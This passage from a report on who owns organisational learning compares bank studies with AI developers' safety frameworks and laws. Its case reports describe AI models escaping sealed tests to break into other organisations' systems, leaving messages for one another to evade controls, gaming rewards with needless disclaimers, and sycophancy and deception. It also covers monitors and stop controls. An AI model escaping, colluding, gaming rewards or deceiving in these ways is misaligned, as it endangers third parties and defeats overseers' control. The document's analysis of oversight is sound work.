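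Part of the explanation is how the two counts build up. An organisation's history can be divided into stretches with the same number of earlier failures. Every stretch except possibly the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because each failure starts a new stretch. Within each stretch, successes therefore seem to lead to failure. The next stretch begins with one more failure on record and, usually, another run of successes, so the failure seems to have helped. Ordinary significance tests are also unreliable with running totals like these. They should give a false alarm about 5% of the time, but with the invented data they did so about half the time.

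Bennett and Snyder then examined more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States. With the standard formula, hospitals appeared to learn a lot from patients' deaths. But when they tested whether a death affected a hospital's next few operations, they found no sign of learning. If anything, a death within a day of surgery made another slightly more likely at the next transplant.

Bennett and Snyder list the rocket and airline studies among those with similar designs, but say their own results do not necessarily refute those studies. Their critique applies more strongly to the rocket study, because it depends on running totals of successes and failures. In the airline study, Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window for each airline's own accidents, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend, and their main result concerns the variety of causes. *Strategy Science*,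 which published the critique, gave it a best paper award in 2026. The judges, quoted in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), thought that without such remedies, qualitative studies are more informative than these large samples. That would favour evidence such as the observations of nurses who worked around the same shortages day after day.

Bennett and Snyder's transplant tests would miss improvements that took longer than about three months. Hospitals averaged about nine days between transplants, and even the longest test covered only the previous ten operations. A surgical team might change a technique within three months, but a hospital that needed a new budget or national guidance would probably take longer.

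### Banks and their risk officers

The bank studies come closest to the question of ownership because they compare reporting lines. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined up to 372 American banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at some banks and to the chief executive or someone else at others.

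Banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and a better return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' investment). Aebi and colleagues also found that more familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or went with worse results. Hopkins would have Boeing's head of safety report to the chief executive, but the banks with that kind of reporting line did worse. The result fits better with letting specialists take a finding to someone above the owner.

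Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the status of risk management as well as its independence. They scored large American banks on factors such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a high score in one year also predicted a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

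Better-run banks may choose better structures. A cautious board might insist on hearing from the risk officer and also refuse to buy risky mortgages, and the bank would then have done well even if the officer had reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues studied hundreds of banks but only one crisis, which began in American housing, and the same reporting line might not help in a different kind of crisis.

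Shareholders' returns are also an indirect measure of learning. A risk officer can prevent a loss by blocking a loan, without anyone changing how the bank works. Returns do not show whether the bank had recorded an earlier failure or acted on it.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, a study of 157 large American banks between 1995 and 2010. Banks that appointed a chief risk officer later held more of the new, riskier kinds of derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). Pernell and colleagues argue that trading managers policed themselves less once somebody else was in charge of risk. Advocates of line ownership make the same objection to safety departments. The study looked at whether a bank had a risk officer at all, so it does not contradict the finding about reporting lines. Appointing a weak risk officer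 could harm a bank even if giving an existing one access to the board would help it.

In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, a conference response to Aebi and colleagues, Kirschenmann (2011) noted that academics had largely neglected these questions until then. By 2015, there was enough research for Ellul to review in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*.

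### The missing comparison

A direct test would follow similar organisations that differ in who owns learning. In one group a senior executive might be responsible for the whole process, and in the other each line manager would own the lessons in their area. Researchers would track every finding and have outsiders check which changes lasted.

The earlier invented calculation gives a rough idea of the size needed. There, more decisive managers raised the number of lasting changes from 17 to 30 out of 80 problems found, or from 21% to 38%. If the fate of each finding were independent of the others, 111 findings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. But findings in one organisation share the same managers and budget, so they tend to succeed or fail together. With 50 findings from each organisation and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their fates, each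 group would need:

111 × (1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 655 findings, or 14 organisations.

The study would therefore need 28 similar organisations, and few boards would let a researcher choose at random which executive gets the power. England has well over a hundred NHS trusts doing similar work, but the national framework gives them all the same kind of owner. Researchers could compare trusts whose executive leads have more or less control over money, though the trusts would have chosen that level of control themselves, as the banks did.

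Bennett and Snyder suggest a cheaper design, which tests whether the same number of past failures leads to more improvement at organisations with a particular practice. The practice could be having a senior owner. This design would avoid the flaw in the standard formula if researchers left out the count of successes, but it would not account for better-run organisations choosing better owners.

Researchers would also have to decide what to count. Serious accidents are too rare to be a useful measure, and reported incidents can mislead, because a good owner may persuade people to report more of them. If the Navy had started recording the 92% of fires in port that were missing from its reporting system, its figures would have risen more than twelvefold even though the number of fires had not changed.

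## AI developers' frameworks, laws and pledges: who is named

A study of this kind at AI developers would first have to establish who owns learning at each company. The best public evidence is the safety frameworks in which companies explain how they judge whether a model is too dangerous to use or release. These frameworks and the laws behind them can be compared by asking who finds problems, who decides what to change, who pays for the change, and who checks that it worked.

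### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Change record* from ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, lists only formatting and editorial changes to the May announcement in September.

OpenAI shares the task of finding problems more widely than any other. Monitoring software, employees, users, regulators and journalists can all alert it to a possible incident. Staff then follow an internal plan to grade the incident and notify the right teams. Response teams contain it and look for the root cause.

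OpenAI commits to less after that. It "takes steps" towards longer-term solutions, and it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record what it learned and deal with unfinished actions. The framework does not specify who decides whether a retrospective is needed. If the response team decides, it may well think its work ended once the incident was contained. English hospitals have a similar choice but must make it under a written plan.

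The section on responsibility names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the EU's code. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. A regulator can use this to identify which company to pursue, but it doesn't help an engineer with a finding that three departments need to act on.

For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its *Preparedness Framework*, an older and broader safety document. In the April 2025 version, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on releases and must provide resources for the framework's work. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive therefore has the authority and money that an owner of organisational learning needs. But the chief executive's duty is to accept or reject a risk, and that duty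 can end long before practice changes.

The rules for revising the newer framework name individual officers. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose changes. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary, and a board committee sees the important ones. OpenAI also promises to reassess the framework at least once a year, and may consider factors such as incidents elsewhere in the industry.

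Many people may therefore propose a change, but the framework does not require any of them to do so after an incident. Lawyers are more likely to notice that the document no longer matches the law than that testers cannot read their own logs. Job titles can also change, and OpenAI has reorganised the Preparedness team, whose head is on the list.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for putting the policy into practice. The officer proposes updates, approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and handles reports that the company has broken the policy. The officer also oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", which few lessons officers in the armed forces can do. In the invented example, the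 officer could have delayed the release and pressed for the nine days of repeated tests. It is less clear that the officer could have made the training department change its course, since the policy does not specify what happens if another executive refuses.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and the plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission, normally learn of these decisions afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival systems create much of the risk anyway.

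The officer runs the policy, helps decide whether a risk is acceptable and receives complaints about breaches. As a safeguard, staff can complain to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member receives complaints about the officer's own conduct. Anthropic has to investigate each complaint promptly, correct any breach it confirms, keep a record and update the board every quarter. This is a fairly complete learning process, but it covers only breaches of the policy. It might never start if a model escaped from a badly sealed test environment while everyone was following the policy.

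Anthropic's Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmap are broader in scope and come close to strategic-level learning. Each Risk Report must review changes in the company's precautions, some decisions to use powerful models internally, and missed goals from the Roadmap. Anthropic created the Roadmap to push through work that needs several parts of the company to cooperate and may conflict with commercial priorities.

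The goals are not binding, however, and Anthropic grades its own progress. In April Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two of them by launching ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both are progress, but neither shows that anyone at the company now works differently.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, published in 2024, illustrates a risk of self-assessment, which is that the people who miss a standard can also relax it. The company found several shortfalls, including a round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months because, it said, rushed tests produce worse results. That reasoning may be sound, and Anthropic volunteered the information.

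The current policy adds outside checks. About once a year, a third party is to review whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The Trust has four members. One of them left in 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Overseers may be less independent of a company that could hire them, though nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee.

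Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July. The first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). This was one of the main promises the officer's post existed to enforce. The 2026 policy keeps the post but no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic can change the policy's contents at any time, so everything rests on trust. The chief executive and the officer cannot change them alone, because the board must approve changes after consulting the Trust.

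### Approving a release and learning after one

Other developers' frameworks also focus on deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, councils of senior staff approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous capability. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, periodically reviews how the company applies the framework. Meta's framework from the same month leaves release decisions to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. xAI's 2025 framework provides for "risk owners", employees responsible for reducing particular risks. Of the roles in these frameworks, this is the closest to an owner of learning, but the title alone does not provide a budget.

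A company does not release a model until someone signs the approval, but its work goes on as before if nobody acts on a lesson from the release. The person who signed may not hear about the problem unless somebody is required to report back.

An approver could still enforce earlier lessons by refusing to sign off on a release until departments had finished the changes they owed. AI developers release models often, so the approver could do this regularly. The Columbia board wanted NASA's technical authority to have a similar power before each launch. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy requires such changes to be finished before the next release. Such a rule would also tempt departments to declare the work finished too early, as line offices at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did even though no launch depended on it.

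### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific about roles. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Signatories have to define four kinds of responsibility for severe risks. They can satisfy this requirement with the following arrangement:

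- A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole system.
- Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, own the risk. They also manage the response to serious incidents.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the owners. This person must not run research or product development.
- Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board an independent opinion on whether the arrangements are adequate.

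Companies also have to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code therefore covers decision-making, resourcing and checking. Like the banks' model, it gives ownership to line management and is weak at handling lessons that cross departments.

A company has two days to make a first report to the authorities if an incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the root cause, what the company has done or intends to do in response, and any related pattern of near misses.

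An executive who must explain a root cause to a regulator has a good reason to find one. But the last deadline starts only when the incident is over, and a company can stop the immediate harm long before it changes the contract or the training that led to it.

OpenAI describes its public framework as a summary of the one it keeps for EU purposes. The full document may name executives whom the summary omits.

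### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It places the most duties on developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they respond to critical safety incidents and how their internal governance ensures they follow it. The law lets each company decide which post does what, and OpenAI's two legal entities show how little detail a company may choose to publish.

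Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, lists other duties, including publishing a safety report before releasing a powerful new model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Business Standard gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

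The state can also penalise a company for breaking its own framework. This makes published promises enforceable, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's commitment to hold a retrospective "if needed" would be hard to break because the wording is so loose.

To comply with the law, Anthropic published a compliance framework separate from its voluntary policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this framework contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the voluntary policy, does cover a review before internal use. If Calvin is right, that review may depend on a promise that California cannot enforce.

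The law is more precise about warnings from employees. A large developer must give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and send whoever makes a report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also show its officers and directors the reports and responses at least once a quarter. Directors who have read a warning cannot later claim they did not know about it, but the law does not make any one of them responsible for fixing the problem.

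### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

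The accord commits the companies to four layers of checks. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and prevent them from breaking into computer systems. The second is an internal team that makes sure the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone else.

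The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the accord's clauses on remediation. Companies will "empower" the internal team to ensure "that any issues are remediated", and the board committee must also ensure this. The team and the committee therefore have a duty to make sure that problems are fixed after they are found. OpenAI's framework does not name anyone who has this duty.

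The accord is less clear about what either of them can order, and it does not give the team a budget or authority over other departments. A sensible company might have the team track each remedy and go to the committee when an executive refuses to act. The team would then resemble a lessons office with direct access to the board. But a company could also take "issues" to mean only faults in its monitoring software. On that reading, the team in the invented example could insist on sealing the test environment but would have no say over the supplier's contract.

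The team may also judge remedies it helped design, so the external auditor is important. National Law Review points out that the accord sets no standards for auditors' qualifications or independence and does not require companies to publish the results. The accord also does not specify what the committee must do if an auditor finds something serious. It creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

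On 3 December the White House announced the first dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. Auditors who arrive early could push for stricter standards, but they would then be testing controls they had helped to design. In early December none of these deadlines had passed, so the dates are evidence only of intentions.

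In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to go further. His proposals include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators embedded in the companies.

The table compares the documents on the four questions.

| Document | Who finds problems | Who decides | Who pays | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two frameworks | Monitoring software, staff, users and outsiders | The chief executive or a delegate, on releases | The chief executive or a delegate | The board and its safety committee oversee decisions |
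| Anthropic's policy | Internal experts, and staff who report breaches | The chief executive and the responsible officer | The officer oversees resources | A third party checks procedures, and outsiders review some Risk Reports |
| EU Code | Teams that assess and monitor risks | Executives who run the risky work | The company, which must provide enough resources | A separate executive and an internal auditor or equivalent |
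| California's law | Staff and the developer's own processes | Each company chooses | Not specified | Each company chooses, and the state can impose fines |
| White House accord | Internal controls and the internal team | Not specified | Not specified | An external auditor and a board committee |

### Schuett's case for three lines and internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a similar structure before any of these documents took its present form. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), he applied the banks' model to AI companies, with research and product teams as the first line and specialists in risk, compliance and ethics as the second. He argued that this would expose risks that nobody was managing, make risk management more effective and help directors oversee executives.

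*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) expands on the role of internal auditors. They could identify safety practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors are useful only if they can recognise a bad practice. The last of these may be a bigger problem at an AI developer than at a bank. Auditors would have to judge whether a test environment is sealed or whether a model deliberately did badly on a test, and many of the people with those skills already work in the teams that need auditing. An auditor who had recently left such a team might be reluctant to criticise it.

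The bank evidence adds other reasons for caution. TSB's auditors did not prevent its computer migration from failing. Pernell and colleagues thought trading managers had left risk to the specialists, and AI researchers might do the same with safety. Nobody has compared AI developers with and without internal audit, so it is not known whether they would respond as banks did.

When a lesson involves several departments, Schuett's proposals do more to check that it is acted on than to settle who owns it. If purchasing, training and release managers had each done part of a remedy, an auditor could tell the board what was missing, but the chief executive or someone with similar authority would still have to get it done.

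### What outsiders can learn

Outsiders can see from a published document that a post exists, but not whether its holder has ever overruled anyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lessons programme also looked thorough on paper. Good wording is easy to obtain. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template safety framework based mainly on the EU Code, with example language and blanks for a developer to fill in. A company could use it to describe sensible responsibilities without deciding how to carry them out. A company may also do more than it promises. For example, OpenAI may hold a careful retrospective after every serious incident without having promised to.

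In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had seen a private version of the August report agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

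Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes a continuing arrangement in which six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. They cannot see user data, legal material or details of how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic cannot block publication, but it can ask for redactions in categories agreed beforehand.

Evaluators with this access could choose a problem the company recorded six months ago, find out who was supposed to fix it and ask the affected teams what had changed. METR's November review was meant instead to test Anthropic's judgement of a risk. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, a full external review also includes recommendations for reducing risk, but the policy does not require Anthropic to answer them. An English health body must at least reply in writing to a recommendation from HSSIB.

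## Case reports: how Anthropic and OpenAI acted on incidents and evaluations

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published long accounts of what had gone wrong in their training and testing. Readers can use them to trace particular findings from the first warning to a change in practice, and to ask who had the power to act at each step.

### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

AI developers train models partly by giving them practice tasks and rewarding good results. Each task runs in a training environment, which includes the problem, the tools the model may use and the software that scores its work. If the scoring is careless, the model can learn to cheat.

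In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. The model had also learned to get a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments that had encouraged these habits. The people running the training could probably do all of this themselves.

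By spring the trouble was too widespread for that. Staff were building environments faster than Anthropic could vet them, and whenever the monitoring software flagged one, a person had to decide whether the problem was real. Some runs had also accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it might teach a model to hide what it is doing.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Specialist teams rebuilt the underlying software, and the company asked each environment's owner to test and repair it. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Every repaired environment then had to pass a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

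This combined local ownership with central control. The people who knew an environment best repaired it, but they could not put it back into use until it was certified. Anthropic does not say who certified it, so it is hard to judge how independent the check was. Someone also needed authority over every team that built environments, because no single team could have stopped the others from adding new ones.

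Anthropic found cases in which a human reviewer had wrongly dismissed the monitoring software's warning about a flawed environment as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Better detection would not have prevented this. Anthropic does not say how often it happened, or whether the reviewers were rushed, poorly informed or reluctant to hold up a colleague's work. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which should help if reviewers were careless but may do less if they were overwhelmed by false alarms.

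To test how much such flaws matter, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments are dangerous, but weaker evidence for the freeze, because the experimental model was probably trained on far more flawed environments than an ordinary model would have been without the freeze.

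### Moving 150 engineers to security

In early April Anthropic's security team also decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It directed a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

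Few of the lessons offices described in earlier sections could have got so many people. The US Navy's maintenance centres and fleet had no arrangement for sharing fire safety staff, even when both were short of them. At Anthropic, a technical team identified the need, and someone with authority over the product teams must have agreed to meet it.

Each team had to satisfy strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and Anthropic says most had done so by early summer. This gave engineers who wanted to get back to their products a good reason to finish the job, but also a reason to judge their own work generously. It would therefore help to know what the criteria were and who decided that a team had met them, but Anthropic has not said.

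Anthropic later admitted that all this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Staff monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually software only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. One of the tests that went wrong dates from April, the month the security effort began. The effort had people, money and a powerful sponsor, but its planners had looked mainly at the company's own systems. The Navy's Learning to Action Board had similarly overlooked contractors.

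### Anthropic's changing account of the test incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, and it stopped all such tests that day when it saw signs of a problem. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which versions of its model Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test and gained access to other organisations' systems. It notified the supplier and the three organisations on 27 July, but was still trying to reach one of them when it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

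The supplier Irregular had provided the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, neither knew that the environments were connected to the internet. As with the Nimrod safety case, each party could assume that the other had checked. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". When a fault lies between two organisations, one of them needs to take responsibility for fixing it in this way, since each could otherwise wait for the other.

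The explanation changed over the next six weeks:

| Date of account | Incidents known | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Three, from a search of 141,006 test runs | An operational failure more than a fault in the models, which took real systems for part of a simulation |
| 31 August | The same three, plus one that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own tests | A failure of operational security, together with biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
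| 9 September | A fourth from Anthropic's tests, followed by a search of about 481 million records | The models tended to misread evidence that the targets were real, and took harmful actions to finish the task |

In July, Anthropic relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, which often described the targets as simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have based such strong claims about what the model believed on that reasoning. Its researchers had rerun parts of one incident, involving a model called Mythos 5, with the evidence changed to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

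An operational failure mainly requires changes from the people who run tests and deal with suppliers, while a fault in the model also requires changes from the people who train it. The operational explanation was probably more comfortable for a company that sells the models. Levitt and March would expect its leaders to hold on to it, but to Anthropic's credit they did not. Anthropic attributes the early mistake partly to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, which seems fair for a report published a week after the search began.

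The fourth incident happened in January, but the first search missed it because the AI agent doing the search overlooked a set of test records. Anthropic found those records in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, so preparing for an independent investigation had already improved the company's own. The wider search covered about 3,400 times as many records as the first. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

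By the end of August Anthropic had built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test and alerts a person. It had also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of practices, such as confirming that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. Anthropic can impose this check on suppliers because it controls their access to the models, whereas the team in the invented example could impose it only on itself. Anthropic found that the blocking software works reliably on the recorded incidents, but this was the company's own test on cases it already knew about.

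The faults in the models have been harder to correct. Anthropic could not find a single root cause. In a simulated task based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The results so far suggest that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. Anthropic has added tests of this behaviour to its checks before release.

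### METR's outside investigation

Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week investigation, which they can extend. The agreement lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. METR could therefore ask who was supposed to confirm that the tests were sealed, which it could not learn from records of a model's behaviour.

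METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. If the eight weeks began around 9 September, they ended in early November. METR did publish an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that it concerned the pace of AI research and was separate from the incident investigation.

METR had already taken part in a faster investigation at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to METR (2026), the original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about how it had compiled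 the data and what was missing. The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had noted.

The investigators studied what the models did between 26 June and 13 July. An OpenAI team had first seen signs of trouble in late May, but the investigation did not cover what happened to that early warning. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how the warning was handled, which is the part of the incident most relevant to ownership.

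METR has since argued that independent researchers should lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR mainly asks what the models did and how their training led to it. An organisation trying to learn from an incident also needs to find out why a warning did not reach someone who could act on it.

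### An early warning at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got around the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of its teams had noticed related behaviour in late May. Models had been leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, both of which the controls should have prevented.

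On 5 July staff opened a security incident after one of the affected systems stopped working. They repaired and later rebuilt the system, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. The leaders responsible for this response did not realise that the models had set up a way to communicate, or how much this mattered. By 8 July the models had found another way, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July.

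Somebody at OpenAI therefore knew an important part of the finding about six weeks before the July response. The people handling that response had the power to change the system, but they treated a problem with the models as a problem with the system. As in the case of the airline whose pilots and maintenance crews had both been rushing, someone had to put two observations together to see what was wrong. OpenAI's account does not identify anyone who had that job.

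OpenAI has since clarified when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. NASA's managers did the opposite before the loss of Columbia, when they asked worried engineers to prove that they needed pictures of the wing.

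OpenAI also had monitors that read the models' written reasoning, but was not using them on these tests. It estimates that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools.

On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network controls and gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The new isolation had failed at least once, so OpenAI had not fully learned the July lesson. But the company accepted a long and expensive halt this time, whereas staff had resumed the tests within days in July.

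OpenAI has also built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It runs on shared infrastructure, so each research team does not have to build its own. The control makes an order to stop easier to carry out, but somebody still has to be willing to give one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry. An engineer on duty may be able to stop one run, but only senior executives can accept that sort of disadvantage for the whole company.

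### Testers' doubts and the sycophancy rollback

OpenAI had faced a less dangerous version of this problem the year before. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users found the new version sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI explained on 2 May that its standard tests had looked good and that a small trial had suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results. It released the new version anyway, and later described this as the wrong call.

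Like lessons staff, the testers could report a doubt but not hold up the release. Their feeling that something was off had no fixed weight in the decision, so nobody had to overrule them formally. OpenAI responded by promising to treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and the figures looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for sycophancy.

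### What test results changed in 2026

By 2026, poor results could interrupt OpenAI's plans. In July the company described limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI controlled the model, the tests and the access, so it could act quickly on what it learned.

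In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its Preparedness Framework already required extra safeguards during development for a model at that level, so managers did not have to invent a response under pressure. No such rule had applied to the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly stronger.

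A few weeks later the company shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that the model did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorised task or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which The Free Press Journal could not identify (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference.

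OpenAI had promised after the sycophancy episode to shelve a model over its honesty, and it did so with GPT-6.1, so that lesson may well have lasted. One important difference is that the doubts about GPT-6.1 came from formal evaluations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether testers' unease would have been enough. The company was also under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident and might otherwise have been less cautious.

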